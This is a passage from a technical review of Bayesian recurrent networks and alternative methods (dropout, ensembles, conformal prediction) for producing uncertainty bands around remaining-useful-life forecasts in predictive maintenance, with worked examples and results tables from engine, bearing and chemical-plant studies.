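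Dropout adds little computation to training. It adds more to forecasting, as *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025) notes, because each extra pass runs the network again. The same review warns that the resulting uncertainty is often poorly calibrated and can change in scale from one dataset to another, which more passes won't fix. In maintenance, the extra computing time is seldom a problem. Park, Choo and Bae (2026), in *Factorized axis convolutional gated recurrent unit with dynamic adaptive pooling*, report 1.3 milliseconds per forecast on a desktop graphics card for a fairly heavy network that processes bearing vibrations. Even 1,000 full passes in sequence would take 1.3 seconds, and one of their two test rigs records vibration only every ten seconds. The passes are independent, so a computer can also run them in parallel, as Sun and colleagues point out. A small processor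 mounted on the machine would leave less time to spare.

### What recent forecasting work uses

Researchers have used Bayesian recurrent networks to predict remaining useful life since at least 2019. *Forecasting remaining useful life* (2019) combined a conventional lifetime model with a recurrent network and fitted both by variational inference, although dropout would have required less computation. *A probabilistic Bayesian recurrent neural network for remaining useful life prognostics* (Caceres, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) accounted for both model uncertainty and data noise. Researchers still use Bayes by Backprop for engines. *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Accounting for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Zio, 2024) paired it with an ensemble on C-MAPSS.

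Monte Carlo dropout remains common in the newest work. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) reports that LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) often use it in battery forecasting. Other researchers make only part of the model Bayesian. *Sequence to sequence network with Bayesian attention* (2025) does this with the attention mechanism, which weights the steps of the sequence, inside an LSTM for bearings and engines. In *Physics-driven Bayesian long short-term memory network for machinery remaining useful life prediction*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to a fully Bayesian LSTM and add physical knowledge of the machine.

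The word "Bayesian" in a title or abstract therefore doesn't reliably indicate what a band contains. Sharma's network for C-MAPSS is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each window forwards and backwards. He calls its output layer Bayesian, but the layer outputs a mean and a variance, and the uncertainty it learns is data noise. *Bifurcated Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, by Nappa, Artetxe and Sierra, uses an LSTM only to classify engines as healthy or worn. A separate network with Monte Carlo dropout forecasts the RUL of the worn engines.

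The band also depends on where the masks are placed. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026), which deals with structures rather than RUL, places them between the layers of an LSTM but not on the recurrent connections between time steps. Park and colleagues apply dropout only in the final layers, after a GRU has processed the vibration history. This takes little computation, since the program could run the GRU once and repeat only the final layers, but the band then excludes uncertainty in the GRU's weights.

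Park and colleagues also smooth each pass's forecasts over time, giving the newest one a weight of 20%, and then take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a nominal 95% band. In their notation, each moment has its own mask. If those masks are independent, the averaging shrinks the standard deviation between passes to about a third of its original value, even though it adds no knowledge about the bearing.

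## The case for reading a wide band as a warning

Engineers who favour Bayesian recurrent networks begin with the shortage of run-to-failure records. Zheng, Paiva and Gurciullo (2020), in *Advancing from Predictive Maintenance to Intelligent Maintenance with AI and IIoT*, point out that factories' existing maintenance records are often inaccurate and hard to interpret. Crews may repair a part long after the fault because they lacked a spare, or replace several parts together for convenience. A master's thesis, *Bayesian variational recurrent neural networks for prognostics and health management* (2020), adds that people can often spot and discard a bad machine translation, but they have no such check on a forecast drawn from a large database and may believe it blindly.

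### Why disagreement should mark weak forecasts

Plausible weight settings should give similar forecasts for an engine like those in the training data, but their forecasts can differ for an unfamiliar engine, especially when the network was trained on few engines. Proponents therefore take a wide spread of forecasts to mean that the data give little support to any single forecast.

The effect is easy to calculate for a much simpler model, a straight line that forecasts RUL from one sensor reading *x*. Take one reading *x*ᵢ from each of *n* training engines, data noise with standard deviation *s*, and a prior so wide that it has no influence. The variance due to model uncertainty is then

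$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\right).$$

Suppose 25 training engines have readings that average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and *s* is 10 cycles. The forecasts of the plausible lines have a standard deviation of 2 cycles for a new engine that reads 50 and about 10 cycles for one that reads 75. With 100 training engines, the standard deviation for the engine that reads 75 falls to about 5 cycles. So the disagreement grows with distance from the training data and shrinks as data accumulate, as the proponents say it should.

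Data noise hides much of this increase. Adding *s*² gives a total standard deviation of 10.2 cycles for the engine that reads 50 and 14.3 for the one that reads 75, so the band is only 40% wider even though model uncertainty has risen fivefold. A planner who wants a warning of weak support would do better to watch model uncertainty separately.

The argument also has to get from disagreement to error. If the posterior is right, the variance of the forecast distribution is, by definition, the squared error to expect from its mean *ŷ*:

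$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y^*-\hat y)^2\,|\,x^*,D\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y^*\,|\,x^*,D).$$

Forecasts with wide bands therefore miss by more on average, although band width is a weak guide to the error for any single engine. Suppose half the forecasts for a fleet have a standard deviation of 5 cycles and half have 15, and the errors are normally distributed. About 0.3% of the first half and 32% of the second will miss by more than 15 cycles. Inspecting every engine with a wide band would catch 99% of these large misses, but about two thirds of the inspected engines would have had forecasts accurate to within 15 cycles.

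The argument depends on a good approximation to the posterior, but variational methods tend to leave out some plausible settings, so the forecasts agree too closely. It also depends on the model being able to represent how the machine wears. If the true relation between reading and RUL is curved, straight lines fitted to thousands of engines will agree almost perfectly and still be wrong. And because the formula depends on the new engine's reading but not on how the engine will fail, a new kind of fault that produces familiar readings gets a narrow band.

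The approximation sometimes needs correction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian CNN-LSTM Framework with Novel Dual Uncertainty Calibration*, built a Bayesian LSTM with convolutional layers for C-MAPSS, then fitted separate corrections to its model uncertainty and data noise. These substantially reduced the calibration error and brought coverage close to the stated levels, so the original bands must have been noticeably off. Good coverage does not establish that the widest bands belonged to the worst forecasts.

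### Fault alarms in a chemical plant

Sun and colleagues tested their dropout network in much more detail than most, though on fault detection and not on RUL. They trained it only on a plant's normal operation, to predict the next reading of every sensor from the readings so far. While the plant runs, the program repeats each prediction 400 times with different masks, which gives a distribution with mean **μ** and covariance **S** for the next set of readings. When the actual readings **x** arrive, it computes

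$$M^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\mathbf{S}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu).$$

With a single sensor, *M* is the number of standard deviations between the reading and the prediction. The program raises an alarm when *M*² exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 5% of samples from normal operation would exceed it.

Their main test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a standard benchmark. It provides 52 variables (41 measurements and 11 control settings) every three minutes. It has 21 faults, and each test run continues for 800 samples after the fault begins. The network had 80 hidden units and learned from only 480 samples.

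Sun and colleagues compared the network with principal component analysis (PCA), which learns how sensors normally vary together and flags readings that break the pattern. Dynamic PCA also uses earlier readings. They ran a full version of each method and a reduced version that keeps only the main patterns.

The plant's own control system copes with three of the faults so well that operators needn't act, so alarms for those should be as rare as in normal operation. The other 18 should raise alarms. Averaging the published rates over each group gives these percentages of samples with an alarm:

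| Method | Normal operation | Three faults that need no action | Other 18 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian recurrent network | 4.8 | 5.7 | 91.5 |
| Reduced PCA | 5.0 | 8.5 | 78.5 |
| Reduced dynamic PCA | 5.0 | 8.7 | 80.0 |
| Full PCA | 4.9 | 20.6 | 94.9 |
| Full dynamic PCA | 5.0 | 26.8 | 95.5 |

The full PCA methods detected slightly more of the faults that mattered, but they raised many alarms while the plant was under control. Sun and colleagues argue that such alarms erode operators' confidence. Even a 5% false alarm rate means about one false alarm an hour at this sampling speed. The reduced methods raised fewer alarms but often missed faults. When the condenser's cooling water changed temperature, reduced PCA raised an alarm on 33% of samples and the Bayesian network on all of them.

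That fault also shows how the bands can help with diagnosis. About 32 variables oscillated at first, and after some ten hours all had returned to normal except the flow of cooling water, which the control system had increased to compensate. The network compared each variable with its own band and identified that flow as the only lasting change, which points an operator towards the cooling water as the cause.

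Sun and colleagues also used real data from an amine tower (a column that removes acidic gases) that had trouble with foaming. Twenty sensors took readings every minute for about two months, and operators logged two foaming events. The network detected both, though two events are too few to estimate a detection rate. Reduced PCA missed the first event and caught only part of the second, while full PCA kept raising alarms long after the foaming stopped. The network also flagged several disturbances that the operators hadn't logged, which the researchers confirmed by inspecting the sensor records.

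The study by Sun and colleagues is good evidence that a recurrent network with dropout can learn what normal operation looks like, but it doesn't support reading a wide band as a warning. Its alarm is triggered when a reading falls outside the band, so a wider band makes an alarm less likely. A reading 6 units from its prediction is three standard deviations away if the standard deviation is 2, but only one and a half if it is 4. If a strange fault made the dropout passes disagree, the band would widen and the alarm might not sound. Sun and colleagues did not test whether wide bands went with large errors.

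The false-alarm rates also don't show that the bands had the right width. If every band were half as wide as it should be, *M*² would quadruple for every sample and so would the threshold, leaving the alarms unchanged. The comparison also lacks an ordinary recurrent network with a fixed band, so the advantage over PCA may come from modelling how the plant changes over time. The best network on the simulated plant was linear.

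### From fault alarms to remaining life

Zheng and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the chemical-plant study, applied the same kind of dropout to a two-layer LSTM that estimated the probability that a C-MAPSS engine would fail within 30 days. In their plots, the median probability rises as failure approaches, surrounded by a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the passes. An ordinary recurrent network raised the probability too early for a number of engines, which in practice would mean unnecessary maintenance. Zheng and colleagues plotted the bands but did not compare their width with the errors.

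Caceres and colleagues gave every weight a distribution, trained the network with Flipout, and compared it on C-MAPSS with ordinary and dropout-based recurrent networks. They reported promising performance and robustness. The thesis on variational networks reports that its model outperformed both types of network and also had low errors on data from bearings, a wind turbine and fatigue cracks. A related thesis, *Bayesian recurrent neural networks for diagnosis of fault modes* (2020), reports outstanding results on C-MAPSS and four experimental datasets. The main claims in all three concern performance, but averaging many plausible networks can improve a forecast whether or not their spread tracks the error. Better accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a wide band signals an unreliable forecast.

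In *Forecasting remaining useful life*, Kraus and Feuerriegel wanted a model that engineers could interpret. Their forecast is the sum of a conventional lifetime distribution, a weighted sum of sensor features and the output of an LSTM. On 100 test engines from C-MAPSS, its mean absolute error was 13.3 cycles, about two more than the 11.2 of a plain LSTM. The error was 17.8 cycles for the best conventional machine-learning model and 27.4 for the best lifetime distribution alone.

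Kraus and Feuerriegel used variational inference to estimate a separate uncertainty for each sensor's coefficient. The standard deviation was 0.5 or less for 15 of the 21 sensors and around 2 for the other six, whose estimated effects were close to zero. This is a small-scale example of the argument from disagreement, because the coefficients stay uncertain where the data provide little information about them. If one of those six sensors began to vary on a new engine, its uncertain coefficient would widen the band. However, Kraus and Feuerriegel examined only the uncertainty of the model's parameters and did not test bands around the forecasts.

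*Utilizing uncertainty information in remaining useful life estimation* fitted non-recurrent Bayesian networks to C-MAPSS by variational inference and by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses gradients to explore the posterior more efficiently. Their accuracy was similar to that of ordinary networks and in many cases better, and a further step that used the uncertainty improved it again. That gain suggests that the uncertainty held some information about the quality of the forecasts, which is closer to what a planner needs than a plot of bands.

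### Changing the readings to lower the uncertainty

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for a model to give a different output. *Getting a CLUE* (2020) applied this idea to uncertainty by finding which input features to change to make a Bayesian neural network more certain. In a user study, people predicted a model's behaviour better after seeing these explanations.

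Andringa, Baptista and Santos (2025), in *Counterfactual explanations for remaining useful life estimation within a Bayesian framework*, brought counterfactuals to a Bayesian LSTM based on the design of Caceres and colleagues. They trained it on FD001, with 30-cycle windows of 14 sensors and labels capped at 120. A search program then looked for small changes to a window that would raise the forecast by ten cycles, lower it by ten, or reduce its uncertainty. The researchers added the altered windows to the training data and trained the network again. Their results include the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives large misses extra weight:

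| Windows added to the training data | RMSE (cycles) | Forecasts within 20% of the true RUL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.56 | 74% |
| Lower uncertainty | 8.47 | 79% |
| Lower RUL | 9.01 | 78% |
| Higher RUL | 9.60 | 70% |
| Both lower and higher RUL | 10.26 | 68% |

Adding the low-uncertainty windows reduced the RMSE by 11%. The extra data can't fully explain this gain, because adding both kinds of RUL counterfactual made the forecasts worse. However, adding the windows with lower RUL gave half the gain, even though they weren't designed to lower uncertainty. Andringa and colleagues also do not report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

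The experiment doesn't establish that narrow bands go with accurate forecasts. It searched for readings that made the network more certain, which can narrow a band without bringing the forecast closer to the true RUL. Andringa and colleagues did not compare band width with forecast error on the unaltered windows.

They also warn against treating a counterfactual as a repair instruction. If poor lubrication has made an engine run hot, the network may forecast a longer life for a lower temperature reading, but the crew still has to fix the lubrication. More recent work on counterfactuals for maintenance has moved away from uncertainty. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) uses a non-Bayesian LSTM, looks for changes that would extend the predicted life, and checks whether the altered readings are plausible.

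### When the width follows wear

Andringa and colleagues found that the uncertainty around their counterfactual forecasts shrank markedly as an engine approached failure. They interpreted this as growing model confidence, because wear is easier to recognise late in an engine's life. But if the width of the band depends on wear, a planner can't read it directly as a measure of the forecast's reliability.

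Thil, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life*, deliberately used uncertainty to measure wear. They trained a non-recurrent autoencoder, a network that compresses sensor readings and then reconstructs them, on healthy engines only. They then measured how much its reconstruction error varied from pass to pass with dropout switched on, and trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to forecast RUL from that variation.

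Forecasts made from the uncertainty alone had an RMSE of 19.7 cycles on FD001, where the RMSEs for four other health indicators ranged from 18.3 to 21.6. On FD003, which has two fault types, the RMSE was 31.2, the worst of the five. Combining the uncertainty with other indicators lowered the FD001 RMSE to 11.2. The spread between passes evidently contains some information about wear, but Thil and colleagues did not test whether it identified unreliable RUL forecasts.

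The same kind of spread can therefore mean opposite things, depending on the training data. A large spread from a network trained only on healthy engines may simply indicate a worn engine, since the training data included no wear. Complete run-to-failure records include plenty of wear, and the bands of a network trained on them may narrow as failure approaches.

Forecast errors also shrink towards the end of life. Sharma's variance-output network had an RMSE of 16.2 cycles on FD001 overall but 5.1 in the last 30 cycles, partly because he gave those cycles extra weight in training. If researchers pool forecasts from all stages of life, any band that narrows with age will appear to track the error, even if it is no wider for bad forecasts than for good ones at the same stage.

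If the standard deviation is 15 cycles for every engine with 100 cycles left and 5 for every engine with 20 left, the 95% bands are about 59 and 20 cycles wide. A rule to inspect any engine whose band is wider than 40 cycles would then select all the engines with 100 cycles left and none of those close to failure.

A fairer test would compare engines at the same stage of life. Basora and colleagues assessed the quality of the uncertainty estimates on N-CMAPSS, but the recurrent studies described here mostly report accuracy or display bands. A planner could also compare each band with the usual width for engines with a similar forecast. If bands around a forecast of 20 cycles are normally 20 cycles wide, one that is 35 wide deserves attention, even though it is too narrow to trigger the 40-cycle rule.

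## The case that simpler methods give bands as good or better

Critics of Bayesian recurrent networks argue that the Bayesian treatment adds computing time without making the bands more reliable. *A Comparative Study between Bayesian and Frequentist Neural Networks* notes that a network with a distribution for every weight trains more slowly than an ordinary one because each training step involves extra operations and random sampling. Monte Carlo dropout avoids most of this extra computation, but critics doubt that the spread of its predictions measures uncertainty at all.

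### What determines the spread between dropout passes

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) tested dropout on a problem with only ten weights, small enough to solve exactly. Dropout either leaves a weight at its trained value or sets it to zero, so it can produce only 1,024 versions of this model. None of them was the true model, so dropout gave the true model a probability of zero. Approximations that gave the weights normal distributions did not rule it out.

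An LSTM with 14 sensors and 64 hidden units has about 3 × 10²³ possible pairs of dropout masks, so the number of versions matters little. A more serious problem is that the training data never change the probability of a mask. Training adjusts a single set of weights, and the engineer chooses the dropout rate, often to get the best accuracy. If the rate is zero, every pass gives the same forecast and the estimated model uncertainty is zero, however few engines the network was trained on.

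Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derived the spread for a very simple network that adds up *K* weights and drops each with probability *p*. If the training labels have an average of *ȳ*, the variance between passes after training is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{K\,p(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2}.$$

The formula includes neither the number of training examples nor their scatter. Verdoja and Kyrki checked it with 500 weights and two sets of labels that both averaged 10, one of them ten times as noisy as the other:

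| Dropout rate | Variance from the formula | Measured, quiet labels | Measured, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

Raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled the variance, while the tenfold increase in noise raised it by less than a third.

The formula also makes the standard deviation proportional to the forecast. With 64 units and a dropout rate of 0.25, it is about 7% of the forecast, or 7 cycles for a forecast of 100 and 1.4 for a forecast of 20. A planner who saw the band narrow as an engine wore out might mistake this for growing confidence, when it narrowed only because the forecast was smaller. Verdoja and Kyrki found the same scaling in larger, non-linear networks. It is strongest when dropout comes just before the output layer, and further non-linear layers can weaken it. Park and colleagues' bearing model may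 be especially prone to it because it uses dropout only in the final layers.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted several models to a wavy curve after removing the middle section from the training data. A Gaussian process, which is a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to whole curves, gave wider bands in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. So did a Bayesian network with weights sampled by MCMC. The band from Monte Carlo dropout had nearly the same width everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, dropout made large errors inside a hole in the data, but its variance was no greater there.

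This weakens the proponents' argument that dropout passes should disagree about an unfamiliar engine, as training does not force them to disagree. But the evidence comes from small non-recurrent networks with a fixed dropout rate of 15%, and Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method.

### Tuning the rate or learning it

Defenders of dropout accept that a fixed rate is a flaw. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) explains that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which must also fit the data. The usual remedy is a grid search, in which the engineer trains the network at several rates and keeps the one that gives held-out data the highest probability. This takes a lot of computation for large networks, particularly if each layer has its own rate.

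Gal and colleagues instead learn the rate during training. A gradient can't pass through an ordinary mask to the rate, so they replace each on-or-off choice with a smooth function of the rate *p* and a random number *u* between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigm}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right).$$

A value near 1 switches the unit off, and a small temperature *t* keeps most values close to 0 or 1. With *p* at 0.25 and *t* at 0.1, a draw of 0.5 leaves the unit on and a draw of 0.9 switches it off. A draw of 0.76 gives a value of 0.63, which switches the unit partly off. Because a small change in *p* produces a small change in the mask, training can adjust *p* along with the weights. The divergence from the prior pushes *p* towards 0.5, and the fit to the data pushes it down more strongly as data accumulate.

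On simulated points scattered around a straight line, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten training points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The model uncertainty shrank as the data grew, which largely answers the objection that dropout ignores the amount of data. The objection about differences between engines remains, because each layer still has one rate for all of them. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) proposes a related correction for a version of dropout with normally distributed noise. The engineer tunes the rate on held-out data, which rescales the standard deviation so that it no longer understates the uncertainty.

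*Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* makes the broader argument that departing from exact inference can't by itself disqualify a method, because all Bayesian inference in deep networks is approximate. A planner can reasonably agree, since what matters in maintenance is whether the bands are wide for the bad forecasts, and showing that a method is Bayesian doesn't establish that.

### The same LSTM at three dropout rates

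In *Uncertainty in Aircraft Turbofan Engine Prognostics on the C-MAPSS Dataset* (2024), Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou measured how much the dropout rate affects RUL bands. They split the 100 training engines of FD001 into 80 for training and 20 for testing, and used the nine sensors most closely correlated with RUL. Their network had two small LSTM layers, each followed by dropout. They compared the bands by adding up each band's width over an engine's life, giving later cycles more weight.

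| Dropout rate | RMSE (cycles) | Weighted band area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 150,188 |
| 0.6 | 1.57 | 247,935 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 645,949 |

Between the lowest rate and the highest, the RMSE rose by less than half a cycle while the band area more than quadrupled. If an engine lasted 200 cycles and its band had a constant width, the two areas would correspond to widths of about 8 and 32 cycles. Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou ask which rate gives the right posterior, and conclude that the calculation of model uncertainty is itself uncertain. They also criticise earlier work for using rates as low as 0.05, which produce narrow bands and may understate the risk.

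In their plots, the bands kept roughly the same width throughout an engine's life, so they didn't show the scaling with the forecast that Verdoja and Kyrki found. A planner also can't use a band of constant width to tell that today's forecast is worse than last week's.

The RMSEs are suspiciously low. Srinivasan, Andresen and Holst, in *Ensemble Neural Networks for Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction*, list 14 methods for FD001 with RMSEs between 12.2 and 17.4 cycles. Padding is one likely reason. Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou extended every record to 362 steps by repeating the last sensor readings and setting the RUL to zero. The average engine in FD001 lasts about 206 cycles, so over 40% of a typical sequence is padding, where the right answer is easy to learn. The network's final layer also receives information from all 362 steps. If the test records were padded the same way, the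 network could use the point where the readings stop changing to work out when the engine failed, even when forecasting from cycle 50. The comparison between dropout rates is still informative, but the network probably wouldn't be as accurate on an engine in service.

The same study compared the LSTM with a hidden Markov model, which represents wear as a series of unobserved stages ending in failure. The Markov model's RMSE was 45 cycles, or 43 with a new formula that accounts for the time already spent in the current stage, and its bands were far wider than the LSTM's. This is a poor test of the two approaches because the Markov model's software accepted only one sensor, whereas the LSTM had nine sensors and the padding.

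### Several ordinary networks instead of one Bayesian network

A deep ensemble is a set of ordinary networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network usually outputs a forecast and a variance. An engineer combines these outputs in the same way as those from repeated passes through a Bayesian network, but doesn't need to set a prior over the weights, use dropout masks or change the training algorithm.

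Training from different random starts can produce more varied networks than dropout does, because dropout's thinned networks all come from one trained set of weights. Djupskås and colleagues found that combining dropout networks from different starts added variation that the dropout masks alone had not. The resulting band did widen in the gap, much like the bands of the two more exact Bayesian methods.

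Nemani, Lu and colleagues, in *Ensembles of Probabilistic LSTM Predictors and Correctors for Bearing Prognostics*, tested an ensemble of five LSTMs on 15 bearings that ran to failure in a laboratory. Each LSTM reads the last 20 values of a vibration measure and predicts the next one. The program feeds the predictions back in, step by step, until the vibration reaches 0.3 inches per second, a limit based on an industrial standard. The number of steps is the RUL. A second ensemble learns the errors of the first and corrects its forecasts, and a final step averages recent forecasts to smooth them. Nemani and colleagues trained on 12 bearings at a time and tested on the other three, with these results:

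| Method | RMSE (minutes) | Forecasts that were too early | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with Monte Carlo dropout | 31.8 | 36% | 4.8 |
| One variance-output LSTM | 23.7 | 68% | 7.5 |
| Five-LSTM ensemble | 21.2 | 68% | 6.3 |
| Ensemble with correction and smoothing | 15.9 | 62% | 3.8 |

The negative log-likelihood penalises a miss more heavily when the band is narrow, and lower values are better. The plain ensemble scored worse than dropout on this measure, although its forecasts were more accurate and erred more often on the safe side. Both gave bands that were clearly too narrow. The full system gave the best result, so part of the improvement came from the correction and the smoothing.

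The comparison also put dropout at a disadvantage, because Nemani and colleagues fixed its rate at 0.1 and gave its network no variance output, which left data noise out of its band. The results are also imprecise because there were so few bearings, and the 95% intervals for the RMSEs of dropout and the plain ensemble overlap. The ensemble's advantage in speed is clearer, since forecasting one bearing's whole history took about five minutes with dropout and under 30 seconds with the full ensemble system.

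Even an ensemble may be more than the task needs. In 2023, Srinivasan and colleagues trained 15 LSTMs on FD001, and their 95% bands covered 95.6% of test engines with an average width of 47% of the range of RULs. In their comparison, a single LSTM from another team covered 95.0% with a width of only 32%, and its RMSE was 12.2 cycles against the ensemble's 15.0. That network outputs a lognormal distribution, which can't extend below zero as a normal band can. The difference in coverage is negligible for 100 engines, but the difference in width is large. The two networks differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the ensemble. (Single variance-output networks also did well in the N-CMAPSS benchmark by Basora and colleagues.)

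Karlsson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remaining Useful Life with Sparse Measurement Data*, a study by researchers at the University of Skövde and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used records from real machines. Technicians had checked eight computer-controlled milling machines at irregular intervals between 2013 and 2022 by measuring how far each strayed from a perfect circle. The researchers filled in weekly values between the checks and trained convolutional networks, not recurrent ones, on windows of ten weeks. Every method made 100 forecasts per window: 100 dropout passes, 100 draws of the weights from variational inference, or one forecast from each of 100 separately trained networks. The table gives the RMSE in weeks, with the calibration error in brackets:

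| Test | Dropout | Variational inference | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later fault on the same machine | 1.34 (0.16) | 2.90 (0.27) | 1.65 (0.07) |
| Machine 2, after training on machine 1 | 8.15 (0.41) | 7.97 (0.47) | 8.19 (0.41) |
| Machine 4, after training on machine 3 | 2.98 (0.33) | 11.85 (0.50) | 2.96 (0.05) |

The ensemble had the best calibration in two of the three tests and tied with dropout in the third, where no method detected the wear in time. Variational inference, the more elaborate Bayesian method, had the worst calibration in all three. It was trained on the assumption that the data noise had a standard deviation of exactly one week, which may have hurt its calibration.

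These results rest on three failures. The first test had only nine forecasts, all leading up to the same breakdown, and the researchers had deliberately paired machines with similar faults. Averaging ten training runs reduces the effect of chance in training but doesn't add failures. The ensemble took about 100 times as long to train as dropout. Five small LSTMs take little compute to train, but an ensemble of 100 networks is simpler than a Bayesian network only in its design.

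### Bands from held-out errors

Conformal prediction avoids the posterior altogether. The engineer can start from any finished forecasting model, including an ordinary LSTM, and set the width of its bands from its errors on engines that played no part in training. The split version, with 99 held-out engines and a target of 90%, works like this:

1. Train the model on the other engines.
2. Pick one moment in each held-out engine's record, forecast the RUL, and take the size of the error as that engine's score.
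3. Sort the 99 scores and call the 90th smallest *q*.
4. For a new engine, extend the band *q* cycles either side of the forecast.

The guarantee comes from counting. Suppose the new engine comes from the same population as the held-out engines, and the engineer picks its moment in the same way. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. It is no larger than *q* if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. For *n* held-out engines and a target of 1 − *α*, the rank to use is

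$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

and the chance that the band contains the true RUL is at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α*. The brackets mean rounding up. The argument doesn't require normally distributed errors, a good prior or even an accurate model. With a poor model, *q* is large and the bands are wide.

High confidence requires many held-out engines. With 99 held-out engines, a 99% band uses the 99th smallest score, which is the largest error. With 98, the formula still gives the 99th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so only an infinitely wide band keeps the guarantee. FD001 has 100 training engines, so holding back 99 would leave one to train on. A 95% band needs at least 19 held-out engines, and a 90% band needs at least nine.

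The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of held-out engines. With 99 engines and a 90% target, the bands' true coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. An unlucky set could produce bands that cover only 85% of future engines.

Using every window from every engine gives more scores, but overlapping windows from one engine are not independent, and an engine that wears unusually fast may produce errors in the same direction for most of its life. Suppose, as an extreme case, that ten held-out engines have 171 windows each and every window from an engine has the same error. The engineer appears to have 1,710 scores, which would be plenty for a 99% band. The formula picks the 1,694th smallest, which belongs to the engine with the largest error. The band therefore covers a new engine only if that engine's error is no larger than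 the largest of the ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 11, or 91%. Real errors vary along a record, so the shortfall from 99% would usually be smaller.

An engineer can use the whole record safely by taking each engine's largest error over its life as its single score. The resulting band has the stated chance of containing the true RUL at every forecast throughout a new engine's life, but it will be wide.

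### Why correct coverage is not yet a warning

In its basic form, conformal prediction gives every engine a band of the same width. Like the equal bands in the invented ten-engine example, these give no hint of which forecasts are badly wrong. To make the widths vary, the engineer can divide each error by an uncertainty estimate *s*(*x*) for that window before sorting:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|y-\hat y|}{s(x)}, \qquad \text{band} = \hat y \pm q\,s(x).$$

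The uncertainty estimate can come from a variance-output network, an ensemble or the spread of dropout passes. The band extends *q* times that estimate on either side of the forecast. If *q* is 2.4, an engine with an estimate of 5 cycles gets a band of 12 cycles either side, and one with an estimate of 15 gets 36.

This correction would remove much of the trouble with the dropout rate. If a lower rate halved the spread for every engine, all the scores and *q* would double, and the final bands would stay the same. But the correction multiplies every estimate by the same number, so it can't change which engines have the widest bands. If dropout gives the smallest spread to the worst forecast, that forecast will still have the narrowest band after the correction. A Bayesian network could therefore still be worth the extra computation if its spread ranked the forecasts better than a simpler estimate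 did.

Average coverage can also hide bands that are too narrow near the end of life, as Robinson's did on FD002. A conformal guarantee allows this if higher coverage on other engines makes up for it. An engineer could calibrate forecasts below 40 cycles separately, grouping by forecast because the true RUL isn't yet known, but that group would need enough held-out engines of its own.

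## The case that bands must come from a model of wear

Conformal and Bayesian bands both come from past records, which don't include future loads, so they are reliable only while operators keep using their machines in the same way. In *Why is the Remaining Useful Life Prediction Uncertain?*, a 2013 paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Sankararaman and Goebel called the unknown future the most important source of uncertainty in these forecasts. They argued that engineers should model how a machine wears, estimate each unknown in that model separately, and calculate the uncertainty in remaining useful life from those estimates.

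### Sorting uncertainty by source

Salinas-Camus and colleagues question the usual advice to engineers when model uncertainty widens a band, which is to collect more run-to-failure records. They point out that some models trained on large datasets still produce wide bands. Data noise and model uncertainty are also hard to tell apart. In earlier work on classification that they cite, estimates of the two had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.99, so cases with high estimates of one usually had high estimates of the other.

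In *Uncertainty in Prognostics and Systems Health Management* (2015), Sankararaman and Goebel object on more philosophical grounds. Data noise partly describes differences between machines, but a planner has to decide about one machine, whose wear has one true value even if its sensors measure it poorly. Sankararaman and Goebel conclude that variation across the fleet should not affect that machine's forecast, and that probabilities should express what the engineer knows about it. This seems too strong, because engineers can check a stated probability only by counting outcomes over many machines, and fleet records are often the best evidence of how fast one machine will wear.

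Their alternative lists four sources of uncertainty: the present, the future, the model and the prediction method. Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou include a fifth, the machine's past, which Eleftheroglou had added in 2020.

| Source | What the engineer doesn't know | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Past | Quality of materials and assembly | Manufacturing records |
| Present | How worn the machine is now | Better sensors or an inspection |
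| Future | Loads and operating conditions to come | The operating plan |
| Model | How wear grows, and at what level the machine fails | Tests of the wear mechanism |
| Prediction method | The error made in combining the other sources | More random samples |

An ordinary recurrent network treats unknown future use as data noise, which more training records can't reduce. A planner may be able to reduce that uncertainty by asking whoever schedules the flights.

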